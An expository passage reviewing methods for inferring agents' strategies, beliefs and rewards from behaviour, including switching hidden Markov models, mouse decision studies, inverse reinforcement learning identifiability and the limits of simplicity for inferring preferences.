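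*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. Participants had 60 seconds to draw a path through all the gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solved some grids, while others required planning up to eight gems ahead. The researchers analysed 65 people who had tried at least 80 of the 90 problems, and compared the number of gems each person collected before first turning back with simulations of planners of different depths. The best match was usually the planner with the minimum depth the problem required. None of the eight fixed-depth planners matched people as well across all the problems.

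That result became weaker when they allowed for random error. Planners that sometimes moved at random fitted the data much better, and the adaptive version still outperformed fixed depths of one to seven, but it could no longer be distinguished from a planner that always looked eight gems ahead. Fitting people's behaviour also required more randomness in deeper problems. There is no obvious reason for errors unrelated to planning to increase with depth, so the random moves in the model may reflect a limit on planning that it does not describe.

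## Inferring which strategy is in use and when it changes

Agents can differ in numerical parameters, such as forgetting rate or planning depth, but they can also use different rules. For example, one agent might follow a cue while another repeats the last winning action. An observer who does not know which rule an agent uses can treat each rule as a separate candidate, with its own policy and unknown parameters, and compute a posterior over the candidates as before.

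This still assumes that the agent uses one strategy throughout. Suppose someone in the guessing game follows the cue 90 per cent of the time for 50 rounds, then guesses at random for another 50. An observer who fits a single strategy will conclude that this person follows the cue about 70 per cent of the time, which is wrong for both halves of the game.

### A hidden label for the strategy

To allow for changes, the observer can use a hidden Markov model, as Wu and colleagues did for their forager's beliefs. The hidden state is now a label for the strategy in use. The model has three parts:

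- a label *zₜ* at each decision, which is one of K strategies;
- switching probabilities M(j, k), the chance that an agent using strategy *j* uses strategy *k* at the next decision;
- a policy πₖ(a | b) for each strategy.

An agent that keeps its strategy with probability 0.95 at each decision uses it for 20 decisions in a row on average, because the expected length of a run is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.95).

The forward-backward procedure works out how probable each strategy is at each moment. The forward pass goes through the record from the start and computes, for each strategy, the joint probability of the actions so far and of the agent now using that strategy:

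fₜ(k) = πₖ(aₜ | bₜ) × Σⱼ fₜ₋₁(j) M(j, k)

The backward pass starts at the end, where g = 1 for every strategy, and computes how probable the later actions are if the agent is using strategy *j* now:

gₜ(j) = Σₖ M(j, k) πₖ(aₜ₊₁ | bₜ₊₁) gₜ₊₁(k)

Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the answer:

P(zₜ = k | all actions) = fₜ(k) gₜ(k) ÷ Σⱼ fₜ(j) gₜ(j)

Suppose an engaged player follows the cue 90 per cent of the time, a lapsed player follows it half the time, and players keep their strategy from one round to the next with probability 0.9. The observer starts with even odds. If a player follows the cue twice and then goes against it, the probability that the player was engaged in the third round is 0.31. If the player then follows the cue in the next two rounds, it rises to 0.50, because the third choice now looks more like a slip. If the player instead goes against the cue twice more, it falls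 to 0.07.

An observer who has to respond while the agent is still acting can use only the forward pass, so the strategy labels are less certain. When the policies and switching probabilities are also unknown, the observer can estimate them by expectation-maximisation.

### Mice that alternate between engaged and biased choice

Rodents in simple perceptual experiments make errors on up to 10 to 20 per cent of trials even when the evidence is strong. The classic explanation is that the animal pays attention on each trial with a fixed probability. This is a hidden Markov model with two labels, attentive and inattentive, in which the label on one trial does not affect the label on the next.

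Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, tested this explanation on 37 trained mice. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, at contrasts from zero to full, and the mouse turned a wheel to indicate the side. Correct answers earned water, while errors led to a burst of noise and a one-second delay. Each policy in the model weighted four inputs: the pattern's contrast and side, a constant preference for one side, the mouse's previous choice, and the previous trial's correct side. These policies describe what influences a choice, without modeling planning or beliefs.

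The model with three strategies predicted choices better than the coin-flipping model for all 37 mice, and its average accuracy was 2.8 per cent higher. In the strategy the researchers called engaged, most mice relied heavily on the pattern. In the other two, they favoured the left or the right. One typical mouse was correct on 90 per cent of trials when engaged and on about 60 per cent when biased. The median mouse was engaged 69 per cent of the time.

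The strategies also lasted much longer than the coin-flipping model predicts. The median expected run was 24 trials for the engaged strategy and 12 or 13 for the biased ones. With a lapse rate of 20 per cent, the coin-flipping model predicts lapses lasting 1.25 trials on average. This clustering of errors is the evidence for switching, because the switching and coin-flipping models can produce exactly the same curve of choices against contrast.

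Ashwood and colleagues also looked at response times, which they had not used in the fit. Response times differed between engaged and biased periods in every mouse, and the most extreme ones came from biased periods. This supports the idea that the labels reflect a real change in the animal. The similarity of the strategies across mice is weaker evidence than it seems, because they started each mouse's fit from a model fitted to all the mice together, and such a fit tends to settle on a solution near its starting point.

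They also found switching in people. Twenty-seven participants judged which of two patches of moving dots moved more coherently, and a model with two or three strategies outperformed the coin-flipping model for 24 of them. Under the two-strategy model, people switched a median of six times per session of about 500 trials. Both strategies used the evidence, but with opposite biases, so there was no clear equivalent of the mice's disengaged periods. The mice and people did different tasks, so the comparison does not show a difference between species.

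Later studies have looked for causes of the switches. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports the finding in its title from an experiment designed to cover the range from drowsy to highly aroused mice. *Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys* fitted the same kind of model to monkeys' decisions to pursue or reject offers and linked the transitions to a region of the brainstem.

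### Giving each intention its own reward

An engaged mouse and a biased one may both want water, but an agent's aim can also change, for instance when a thirsty animal has drunk enough. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023) give each hidden label its own reward function and call the label an intention.

Their method, latent-variable inverse Q-learning, runs the soft choice rule backwards. With an inverse temperature of 1, the rule implies that

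Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) = log π(a | s) − log π(b | s)

If an animal turns left at a junction 80 per cent of the time and right 20 per cent, the value it places on turning left must exceed the value it places on turning right by log 4, or about 1.39. Part of an action's value comes from what the animal can do afterwards, so the algorithm subtracts the discounted future value and attributes the rest to the action's immediate reward.

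The method again uses expectation-maximisation to handle several intentions. It solves for each intention's reward separately, weighting every stretch of behaviour by the probability that it belongs to that intention.

The researchers first simulated an animal on a 15-by-15 grid that was hungry in 70 per cent of episodes and thirsty in the rest. When hungry, the animal received a reward for food and a penalty for water, and when thirsty, the reverse. The method separated the hungry episodes from the thirsty ones and recovered both reward functions, while a version with a single reward function produced a mixture of the two that matched neither.

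The researchers then analysed mice exploring a labyrinth with 127 junctions and endpoints and a single water port. When they fitted the model with two intentions, one led the mice straight to the water and the other led them back to the entrance, where they stayed. The first dominated early and gradually gave way to the second. The researchers named these intentions "Thirsty" and "Tired", but the names are their own interpretation, because the method infers only where the mice wanted to go. A mouse that had drunk enough might also leave the water port and rest.

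In a third dataset, mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. The water moved to the other spout after at least 20 trials, once the mouse had chosen correctly on 75 per cent of the last 15. The model with three intentions found these patterns:

| Intention | What the mouse tended to do | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Repeat a choice that won, switch after a loss | 86% |
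| Win-stay | Repeat a choice that won, choose at random after a loss | 64% |
| Exploration | Switch spouts whether it had won or lost | 56% |

The mice explored mostly just after the water had moved, and were more likely to explore if they had been exploiting just before. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues take this as a sign that the exploration was deliberate. They described the mouse's situation by its last three choices and their outcomes, so they didn't need to write the task as a POMDP. But if a mouse also keeps track of older evidence about when the water tends to move, a change in its belief alone could appear in this model as a change of intention.

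### Separating a change of strategy from a change of belief

The person looking for a phone goes from the bedroom to the kitchen because an unsuccessful search has changed their beliefs, not their strategy. *Belief dynamics extraction* (2019) shows how easily the hidden states of a switching model can pick up such changes in belief. It fitted a switching model to foraging behaviour and found that the hidden states matched the structure of the agent's beliefs. In data from a freely moving monkey, some of these states corresponded to waiting in expectation of a reward.

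One solution is to estimate the beliefs first. Alefantis, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct policy identification via model-based belief update*, studied a monkey that moved between three food boxes with unreliable colour cues. They used a simulator of the task to estimate the monkey's belief at each moment, assuming it had already learned how the boxes worked. They then fitted a hidden Markov model in which each label stood for a policy mapping beliefs to actions. If the monkey acted differently only because its belief had changed, that would therefore not count as a switch in policy.

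In a simulated test, an agent alternated between behaving like a real monkey and moving at random, and the method identified both policies. When Alefantis and colleagues applied it to real data and allowed three policies, it found three. But the method rewards policies for differing from one another, so this result alone does not show that the monkey had three strategies. The researchers left comparing different numbers of policies for later.

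The agent's belief may also determine which strategy it uses. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (Poschl, 2025) models this within active inference, a theory that describes both perception and action as ways of reducing prediction error. A value profile specifies which outcomes the agent prefers, which actions it favours by habit, and how consistently it chooses. Each hidden state of the world has a profile, and the agent mixes the profiles according to how probable it thinks each state is.

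In the simulated task, an agent chose between two options or asked for a hint about which was better. The better option gave a reward 90 per cent of the time in a stable environment and 70 per cent of the time in a volatile one, where the options swapped every ten trials. The inverse temperature was 4 in the stable profile and 2 in the volatile profile, and the preference for hints was 0.5 and 3 respectively. An agent in Poschl's model that gave the volatile environment a probability of 0.6 would blend the two profiles, acting with an inverse temperature of 2.8 and a hint preference of 2. That probability describes the agent's own uncertainty about its environment, whereas in the mouse model a probability of 0.6 for a strategy describes the observer's uncertainty about which strategy the mouse is using.

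Poschl compared models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better. On data generated by the profile model, that model scored 72.8, compared with 180.7 for a model with fixed settings and 161.7 for one whose consistency depended on the agent's uncertainty about which option was better. When this uncertainty-based model generated the data, the fixed model scored better.

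The recovery of the profiles was less successful. The inverse temperatures of 2 and 4 were both estimated as 5, but the search considered only 1, 2.5 and 5. The hint preferences were estimated as 6 and 1, which Poschl interprets as evidence that the agent adapts by changing its preferences rather than its consistency. But the fitted preferences were multiples of the original 3 and 0.5, and both reported fits used the same multiple, so the sixfold ratio between them came from the design and was not learned from the behaviour. Poschl used no human or animal data.

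### Watching people plan

Many ways of planning lead to the same final choice. *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies* notes that models based only on the information people received and the choices they made sometimes supported conflicting explanations equally well. Process tracing addresses this by also recording which information people look at and in what order.

Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies*, used a game in which people move a spider through a web along one of six three-step paths. Every place on the web hides a gain or loss of up to $48 in the game, and the player can pay $1 to reveal one by clicking on it. The largest gains and losses lie at the ends of the paths, so a good planner looks there first and stops after finding the highest possible gain. Someone who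 clicks on the nearest places first is planning differently, even if both players choose the same path.

The researchers listed 79 strategies by reading through people's clicks and adding a strategy whenever none already on the list fitted. The strategies include looking only one step ahead, working backwards from the best ending, and not planning at all. Each strategy scores possible clicks on 51 features, such as how far ahead a click lets the person see, and the soft choice rule turns the scores into probabilities.

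The model assumes that a person uses one strategy for a whole round, then either keeps it or jumps to one of the other 78, all equally likely. Jain and colleagues also tried versions in which people moved gradually between similar strategies, but abrupt jumps fitted better. They inferred each person's strategies with the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable sequence. Unlike the forward-backward procedure, it does not give the probability of each strategy in each round, so it does not show where a second strategy was almost as likely.

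For 2,500 simulated players who used only strategies from the list, the method identified the right strategy in 80 per cent of rounds and the right one of 13 broader types in 92 per cent. A test with 164 real people compared three kinds of training. The inferred frequency of near-optimal planning was 58 per cent when feedback told people which click the best strategy would have made, 31 per cent without feedback, and 24 per cent when feedback covered only their moves. The researchers knew which strategy the feedback on clicks taught, so the increase is good evidence that the labels reflect real differences in planning.

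The list came from the same experiment, so it may leave out strategies that people use elsewhere. Having to click may also change how people plan. In earlier studies of simpler choices, people looked at less information when they had to click for it than when researchers tracked their eyes.

A more direct way to learn the label is to have the agent report it. *BEAC* (2025) trains robots to find and push objects they cannot see. It assumes that human demonstrators signal whether they are exploring or doing the task, for example by pressing a button.

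### Behaviour as short programs

An observer who chooses from a list of strategies can find only those on the list. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) instead uses a large language model to propose strategies as short Python programs. Its authors, Jha, Huang and colleagues, argue that much everyday behaviour follows scripts. For example, a driver can predict what someone stepping onto a pedestrian crossing will do without knowing that person's destination or beliefs.

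Their method, ROTE, works as follows:

1. The language model reads a record of what the agent saw and did, and writes many programs that could have produced it.
2. Each program predicts one action at each step. That action receives probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally.
3. Bayes' rule combines these probabilities with a prior that favours shorter programs.
4. The observer runs the most probable programs to predict the next action, and weights each prediction by the program's posterior.

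With six possible actions and ε set to 0.1, for example, the action a program predicts has probability 0.9 under that program, and each other action has probability 0.02. If two programs predict different actions and one is right, the odds shift in its favour by a factor of 45, so a few such actions can be enough to choose between them.

A program can also contain its own rules for switching. A guard who patrols until an intruder appears and then gives chase changes behaviour but may be following a single program. *Program-Based Strategy Induction for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found such a program for a task in which monkeys chose among three options. The program picks at random until it wins, repeats the winning choice, and picks at random again after a loss. It matches a scheme that Ebitz and others proposed for the monkeys in 2018. But the monkeys' choices and brain activity did not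 quite fit the assumption that the next state depends only on the present one, so their real strategy was probably more complicated.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where agents moved around walls and carried coloured blocks. Ten people acted out ten scripts, and another 25 people tried to predict what a player would do next. ROTE predicted the next action about as accurately as people did, and better than the other methods tested, including one that used inverse planning. It did better than people on repetitive patterns, such as moving in an L-shape, and worse on goals such as taking all the pink blocks to a corner. Its programs still worked when the researchers moved a scripted agent to a new layout, though less well.

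The human players followed instructions to act out a script, which favours a method that looks for scripts. The results therefore do not show how much of people's spontaneous behaviour is scripted. In a household simulator where AI agents did chores with only partial information, requiring the programs to have a fixed set of states made predictions significantly worse than allowing any code. Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit such cases better. ROTE also predicts only actions, so an observer has to interpret the program to learn what the agent believes.

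### Choosing the number of strategies

Adding a strategy almost always improves a model's fit to the data it was trained on, so researchers need another way to choose the number of strategies. Ashwood and colleagues tested each model on sessions they had left out of the fitting. Models with four or five strategies predicted these sessions slightly better than the model with three, but adding a fourth mostly split the engaged strategy into two versions with slightly different biases. They kept three because the result was simpler and easier to interpret. For 15 mice in another task, they chose four strategies, and the extra one was to repeat a choice that had been rewarded.

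An alternative is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each parameter, and this penalty grows with the amount of data. In the mouse model, going from three strategies to four adds 11 parameters: four weights, six switching probabilities and one starting probability. With 3,000 trials, BIC would favor four strategies only if the fourth improved the fit by more than about 0.02 bits per trial. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues used BIC to choose two intentions for the labyrinth, although adding more intentions kept improving predictions for held-out data. For the two spouts, BIC supported either two or three intentions, and they chose three because it made more biological sense.

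If the policy for one strategy is slightly wrong, an extra label can make up for the error, and with enough data it will improve predictions even if the agent has no extra strategy. The number of labels is therefore partly a decision about how finely to describe the agent. Using one label at each moment is also a simplification. Neuroscience News' *One Brain, Multiple and Simultaneous Alternative Decision Strategies* reports on a mouse study led by Fanny Cazettes, which found that the brain can compute several strategies at once. A label may describe the strategy that controls the animal's actions while the brain is computing others.

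### Telling switching from drift and learning

A model that allows only discrete strategies will divide a gradual change into discrete pieces. Suppose a learner's accuracy rises steadily from 50 to 90 per cent. A model with two strategies will tend to label the early trials lapsed and the later ones engaged, perhaps with some alternation in the middle. Accuracy that keeps rising among trials with the same label is a warning sign, since it should stay level if the learner has two fixed strategies. Conversely, averaging across people can make abrupt changes look gradual, because the group's average rises smoothly when each person switches at a different time.

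Ashwood and colleagues reduced the problem by using only mice that had finished learning the task. They also compared their model, which switches among three strategies, with PsyTrack, in which the weights on the same four inputs drift a little on every trial. The switching model predicted held-out trials better for all 37 mice. To interpret this result, they simulated animals that switched and animals that drifted. The switching model did clearly better on the animals that switched, but the two models did about equally well on those that drifted. The switching model's clear advantage in the real mice therefore counts against this kind of gradual drift, though other forms of gradual change could give different results.

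The labyrinth data support the same conclusion. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues compared their switching model with one in which rewards change smoothly over time. The two predicted about equally well when each had a single reward function, but the switching model predicted substantially better when it had several intentions. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) extends the smooth approach by describing behaviour as a changing mixture of reusable patterns, from which an observer can also recover changing rewards.

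Learning and switching can also happen together. *HMM for Discovering Decision-Making Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning Experiments* (2024) models people as alternating between choosing based on learned rewards and choosing at random, with a probability of switching that can change during the experiment. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) adds response times to a similar model and assumes that people keep learning from rewards while choosing at random. An observer could test this assumption by examining the first few reward-based choices after a long period of random choice. Those choices should reflect rewards received during that period if the assumption is right, and only earlier rewards if it is wrong.

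## Why different beliefs and aims can produce the same actions

Quite different settings may fit an agent's actions equally well, so an observer who finds settings that fit has not necessarily found the right ones. The observer can sometimes tell them apart by watching for longer, but in other cases no amount of watching would help.

Two candidate models are observationally equivalent if they give the same probability to everything the observer can see. A model is identifiable if no two of its settings are observationally equivalent, so unlimited data would single out one setting. Chang and colleagues apply these definitions to POMDPs, where the observer sees cues and actions.

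Equivalent candidates have the same likelihood after any sequence of actions, so the odds between them never change. If the observer initially thinks one is three times as probable as the other, the odds are still 3 to 1 after a million actions. One candidate can therefore have a much higher posterior probability than the other even though the data did not distinguish them. When the problem is only a shortage of data, the odds change, but slowly. For example, the simulated agents with forgetting rates of 0.4 and 0.6 often acted alike, but further actions distinguished them.

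### How a second cue separates two agents

In the earlier guessing game, the observer knew that a win was worth 1 point to the agent and only had to infer how much the agent trusted the cues. Suppose the observer also doesn't know how much the agent cares about winning. Agent A thinks the cues are right 80 per cent of the time, and values a win at 1 and a loss at −1. Agent B thinks they are right 60 per cent of the time, and values a win at 3 and a loss at −3. Both have an inverse temperature of 1.

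| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in "left" after one cue pointing left | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Value of guessing left | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6 |
| Probability of guessing left | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| Belief in "left" after two cues pointing left | 0.941 | 0.692 |
| Value of guessing left | 0.941 − 0.059 = 0.882 | 3 × (0.692 − 0.308) = 1.154 |
| Probability of guessing left | 0.854 | 0.910 |

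The value of guessing right is always the negative of the value of guessing left, so the soft choice rule gives a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2v)) for guessing left, where *v* is the value of that guess. After one cue, *v* is 0.6 for both agents, so an observer who shows only one cue per round cannot tell them apart, however many rounds they play.

After two agreeing cues, Bayes' rule gives A a belief of 0.8² ÷ (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.941 and B a belief of 0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.692. B's belief has risen less, but B cares three times as much about the result, so B now follows the cues more often than A.

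The difference is small, so if the agent is A, the observer needs an average of about 185 rounds with two agreeing cues to reach odds of 20 to 1. Rounds in which the two cues disagree don't help, because they return both agents to a belief of 0.5. With 20 agreeing cues per round, the observer needs only eight or nine rounds on average, because both agents are practically certain where the object is and the probabilities depend only on the stakes (0.881 for A and 0.998 for B).

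Extra cues can't resolve every ambiguity. An agent that values a win at 3 and has an inverse temperature of 1 behaves exactly like one that values it at 1 and has an inverse temperature of 3, because the soft choice rule uses only the product of the two. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, notes that rescaling the rewards can be equivalent to changing the amount of noise. Researchers usually fix either the reward scale or the noise scale by convention. Ratios between rewards are safer to interpret because they don't depend on that choice. For example, if a traveller's estimated penalty is 0.1 per minute and 0.5 per dollar, the traveller values time at $12 an hour, and doubling both penalties gives the same figure.

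### Rewards that leave behaviour unchanged

The soft choice rule depends only on differences between the values of the available actions. If every action in some state becomes worth 5 more, the agent acts as before, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes. A policy therefore contains less information than a full set of rewards. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, there are 30 rewards to infer, but an exactly known policy gives only 20 independent probabilities, because the three in each state add up to one. Rawat and Rust point out that the discount factor and the agent's assumed transition probabilities may also be unknown.

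Suppose a commuter can walk to work along Park Street, through a park, or Market Street, through a market, and takes each street half the time. The rest of the walk from either the park or the market is worth 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the commuter doesn't care about the route, each street is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. But the commuter might instead gain 4.5 from turning into Park Street and lose 5 on leaving the park. Park Street is then still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 9, so the commuter still takes each street half the time.

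The observer can make the same kind of change everywhere at once. For any function *h* that assigns a number to each state, the rewards

r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) h(s′) − h(s)

lead to the same policy as the original rewards *r*. In the example, *h* is 5 in the park and 0 elsewhere. The agent receives an advance for an action that leads to a state and repays it on leaving that state. Computer scientists call this potential-based reward shaping. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour in one environment identifies rewards only up to such changes, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the rewards can also take any values in situations the agent never reaches.

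This ambiguity does no harm while the environment stays the same. But suppose the city closes the park and diverts Park Street through the market. If the commuter doesn't care about the route, both streets are still worth 9. If the commuter gains 4.5 from turning into Park Street, that street is now worth 4.5 + 9 = 13.5, because the commuter no longer has to leave the park. With an inverse temperature of 1, this commuter would take Park Street 99 per cent of the time.

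The predictions differ because the second explanation assumes that the commuter gains from turning into the street itself. If the commuter instead gained 4.5 from arriving in the park, the closure would remove that gain, and the two explanations would agree again. Before the closure, turning into the street always led to the park, so no observer could have told which of the two the commuter enjoyed.

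Rawat and Rust describe an experiment by Fu and others in which this kind of ambiguity had practical consequences. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk from demonstrations, and the researchers then disabled two of its legs. One method had learned a reward that incorporated the dynamics of the original body, and with that reward the robot failed completely. Another method estimated *h* separately from the reward, and with its reward the robot developed a new crawling gait. The second method is guaranteed to recover the true reward only if movements have no randomness and rewards depend on the state alone.

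An observer can remove the ambiguity by knowing the reward for one action in every state. If the observer knew that going on from the park to work had a reward of 10, they could rule out the explanation with a loss of 5. Rawat and Rust cite a study by Lee and others of people reading serialised fiction, which assumes that giving up on a story has a reward of zero. That seems reasonable, but if such an assumption is wrong, the observer can't detect the error from the behaviour, because the model fits it equally well with the wrong rewards.

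Another way to remove the ambiguity is to watch the agent in a second environment, as an observer could do after the park closed. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and others that observing an agent in two environments identifies its rewards, up to a constant, if the environments' transition probabilities differ enough. An observer may not need to remove the ambiguity, because some predictions about new conditions are the same for every reward function that fits the observed actions.

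A good fit alone is very weak evidence about an agent's rewards. Suppose an animal turns left at a junction 80 per cent of the time, and the observer sets the reward for each turn to the logarithm of its probability, which is −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right. If the observer does this in every state, the value of being at the junction is log(0.8 + 0.2) = 0, and every other state also has value 0 because its action probabilities sum to 1. The future then adds nothing to the value of an action, and the soft choice rule reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator. It fits any policy perfectly by assuming that the agent prefers whichever actions it takes more often.

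### Beliefs that stand in for rewards

To separate beliefs from rewards, economists commonly assume that the probabilities the agent believes are the true ones (rational expectations). They then infer the rewards.

Sometimes it is safer to assume the rewards and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and others assume that winning a game is worth 1 to the server and losing it is worth 0. The researchers infer from the direction of the serves how the players think each direction affects their chance of winning. A tennis player's aim is unusually clear, but the researchers still had to restrict the form the beliefs could take.

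If the observer assumes the wrong beliefs, the inferred rewards will also be wrong. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. For example, a traveller who never takes the fastest train may dislike trains, not know about that train, or be unable to climb the station steps. A model that assumes everyone knows about every route and can use it will infer a dislike of trains in all three cases. If a rail company responded by improving the seats, it would help only the travellers who do dislike trains.

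### What an observer can identify in a POMDP

Chang and colleagues worked out what an observer can identify when the state is hidden but the agent and the observer see the same cues. They prove that the observer can't recover everything in general. According to their main theorem, the observer can recover the hidden transition and cue probabilities, and the rewards of every action but one, if the observer already knows:

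- the number of hidden states;
- the agent's initial belief;
- the discount factor;
- the distribution of the private shocks that make the agent's choices vary;
- the rewards of one reference action in every state.

Economists already needed the last three for agents that see the full state. A POMDP adds two requirements, the number of hidden states and the initial belief. Chang and colleagues leave open whether an observer must know the number of states. In practice, they suggest using expert knowledge, such as the number of stages of a disease, or trying several numbers to see which best explains the behaviour.

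The proof recovers the unknowns in this order:

1. The observer uses the frequency of each cue after each history to work out the hidden transition and cue probabilities. According to the theorem, two periods of data are enough.
2. With these probabilities and the initial belief, the observer computes what the agent believed at each step.
3. The frequency of each action at each belief gives the difference in value between that action and the reference action.
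4. The known rewards of the reference action give its value, and therefore the values of all the other actions.
5. The observer subtracts the discounted future value from each action's value, which leaves its immediate reward at each belief.

The reward for an action at a given belief is the average of its rewards in the hidden states, weighted by how likely the belief makes each state. The observer can therefore solve for the reward in each state by comparing the rewards at different beliefs. For example, if maintaining an engine has a reward of −2 when the manager is 90 per cent sure that it is in good condition, and −6 when the manager is 50 per cent sure, then the reward is −1 for a good engine and −11 for a bad one.

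The first step of the proof works only if the data include enough different starting beliefs, a condition the theorem doesn't list. Suppose an agent starts out thinking that two hidden states are equally likely, and a warning light comes on 70 per cent of the time. The light might come on 90 per cent of the time in one state and 50 per cent in the other, or 80 per cent and 60 per cent. The proof treats the 70 per cent average as enough to determine both rates, but with a single starting belief it isn't. Later cues may narrow down the possibilities and still leave more than one.

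Hidden states can be hard to identify even for an observer who can try any sequence of actions. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) constructs two different POMDPs whose cues have the same distribution whatever the agent does. Both predict future cues equally well, so an observer can't tell from good predictions which set of hidden states is real.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's internal model is correct. The observer learns the transition and cue probabilities from the cues, then attributes the same probabilities to the agent. This assumption removes the ambiguity between beliefs and rewards, but it also means the theorem doesn't cover the simulated forager that overestimated how often food appeared, or any other agent with a mistaken model of the world.

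### Why the initial belief matters less over time

An observer rarely knows an agent's initial belief. Chang and colleagues prove that the initial belief matters less as the record grows, because agents who see the same cues move towards the same belief.

Their simulation of bus engines provides numbers for an example. Each month, an engine in good condition stays good with probability 0.949, and one in bad condition stays bad with probability 0.988. The mileage rises in units of 2,500 miles, going up by two units in 59 per cent of months if the engine is good and in about 6 per cent if it is bad. Suppose one manager initially gives the engine a probability of 0.9 of being good and another gives it 0.1, and the mileage then rises by two units every month.

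| | First manager's belief that the engine is good | Second manager's belief that the engine is good |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| After one month | 0.938 | 0.497 |
| After two months | 0.943 | 0.860 |
| After three months | 0.943 | 0.934 |

After three months, the observer can predict both managers' decisions almost as well without knowing their initial beliefs. This is partly because the engine's condition can change. If it could never change, a manager who began completely certain of the wrong condition would stay certain, as long as the cues remained possible under that condition.

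Chang and colleagues simulated 3,000 buses for 100 months, giving each manager a random starting belief. Their estimates were within 0.006 of the true probabilities and 0.012 of the true rewards when they gave the method the starting beliefs, and almost the same when they did not. With only eight months of data, uncertainty about the starting beliefs changed the estimated probabilities by less than 0.1 in total. The simulated managers met all the method's assumptions, including a correct internal model.

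### The hidden condition of real bus engines

Chang and colleagues then applied the method to Harold Zurcher's decisions about the buses with 1975 engines. Their POMDP achieved a log-likelihood of −3,819, compared with −4,495 for Rust's model. The results list 11 parameters for the POMDP and 6 for Rust's model, but the extra parameters are too few to account for the difference. The AIC penalty for five more parameters is only 5 points of log-likelihood, and the improvement is 676.

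But the log-likelihood covers the monthly mileage as well as Zurcher's decisions, and Chang and colleagues don't report the two separately. Each bus's mileage was strongly correlated from one month to the next. Rust's model doesn't allow for this correlation, but a model with a lasting hidden condition does. Much of the improvement may therefore come from predicting mileage better, which is not evidence about how Zurcher made decisions.

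The estimates can also be explained in more than one way. Chang and colleagues suggest that buses in the supposed bad condition covered fewer miles because the company believed their engines were worse and used them less. But a bus on a slow city route would also cover fewer miles, and might wear out its engine faster, even if no one had judged its condition. Records of how the company assigned buses to routes could help decide between these explanations.

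The cost estimates illustrate the problem of scale. The model measures costs relative to the size of Zurcher's private shocks, so Chang and colleagues used the reported average replacement cost of $7,513 to convert them to dollars. For an engine with 300,000 miles, the perceived monthly maintenance cost is about $28 if the engine is in good condition and $120 if it is in bad condition. The estimate for good condition is no larger than its standard error, so the ratio between the two costs is very uncertain.

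### When the planning method is unknown too

All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns beliefs and rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the rewards into a policy and includes all the person's biases. They assume the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy, so their argument does not depend on a shortage of data.

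For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from those rewards. For example, a planner could ignore the rewards and always do what the person does. Without assumptions about the planner, an observer therefore can't rule out any reward function from the person's behaviour. Whatever a helper does, its loss under at least one of these reward functions will be at least half the worst possible loss. Watching the person in more environments may not help, because the person might be irrational in all of them.

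An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the rewards. They prove that three degenerate explanations are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and just follows the policy.
- The person is rewarded for doing exactly what the policy prescribes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
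- The person is penalised for doing what the policy prescribes, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these needs little more than a program for the policy itself. Any other explanation also has to generate the policy, so it can't be much shorter. Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a reasonable explanation from its reverse. For example, a chess player who usually wins may want to win and choose good moves, or may want to lose and choose moves that are terrible for losing. Reversing both the rewards and the planner leaves every move unchanged and adds very little to the program.

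Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that simplicity favours the wrong explanation also requires the reasonable explanation to be noticeably longer than the degenerate ones. They argue for this informally and present it as a conjecture. A reasonable explanation has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and may change their own answers when someone argues with them. Nobody has found a simple procedure for deriving people's aims from their behaviour, though many have tried over a long time.

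This conjecture is open to dispute. A reasonable explanation may be long, but human behaviour is complicated, so that explanation may still be the shortest way to generate it. If people pursue aims by imperfect planning, the shortest program for their behaviour might simulate that planning. The degenerate explanations would then have to include the reasonable one and would be slightly longer. The argument also seems too broad. A physicist could describe the universe as an initially empty space with a "law" that lists every later event, but few people would conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of physics.

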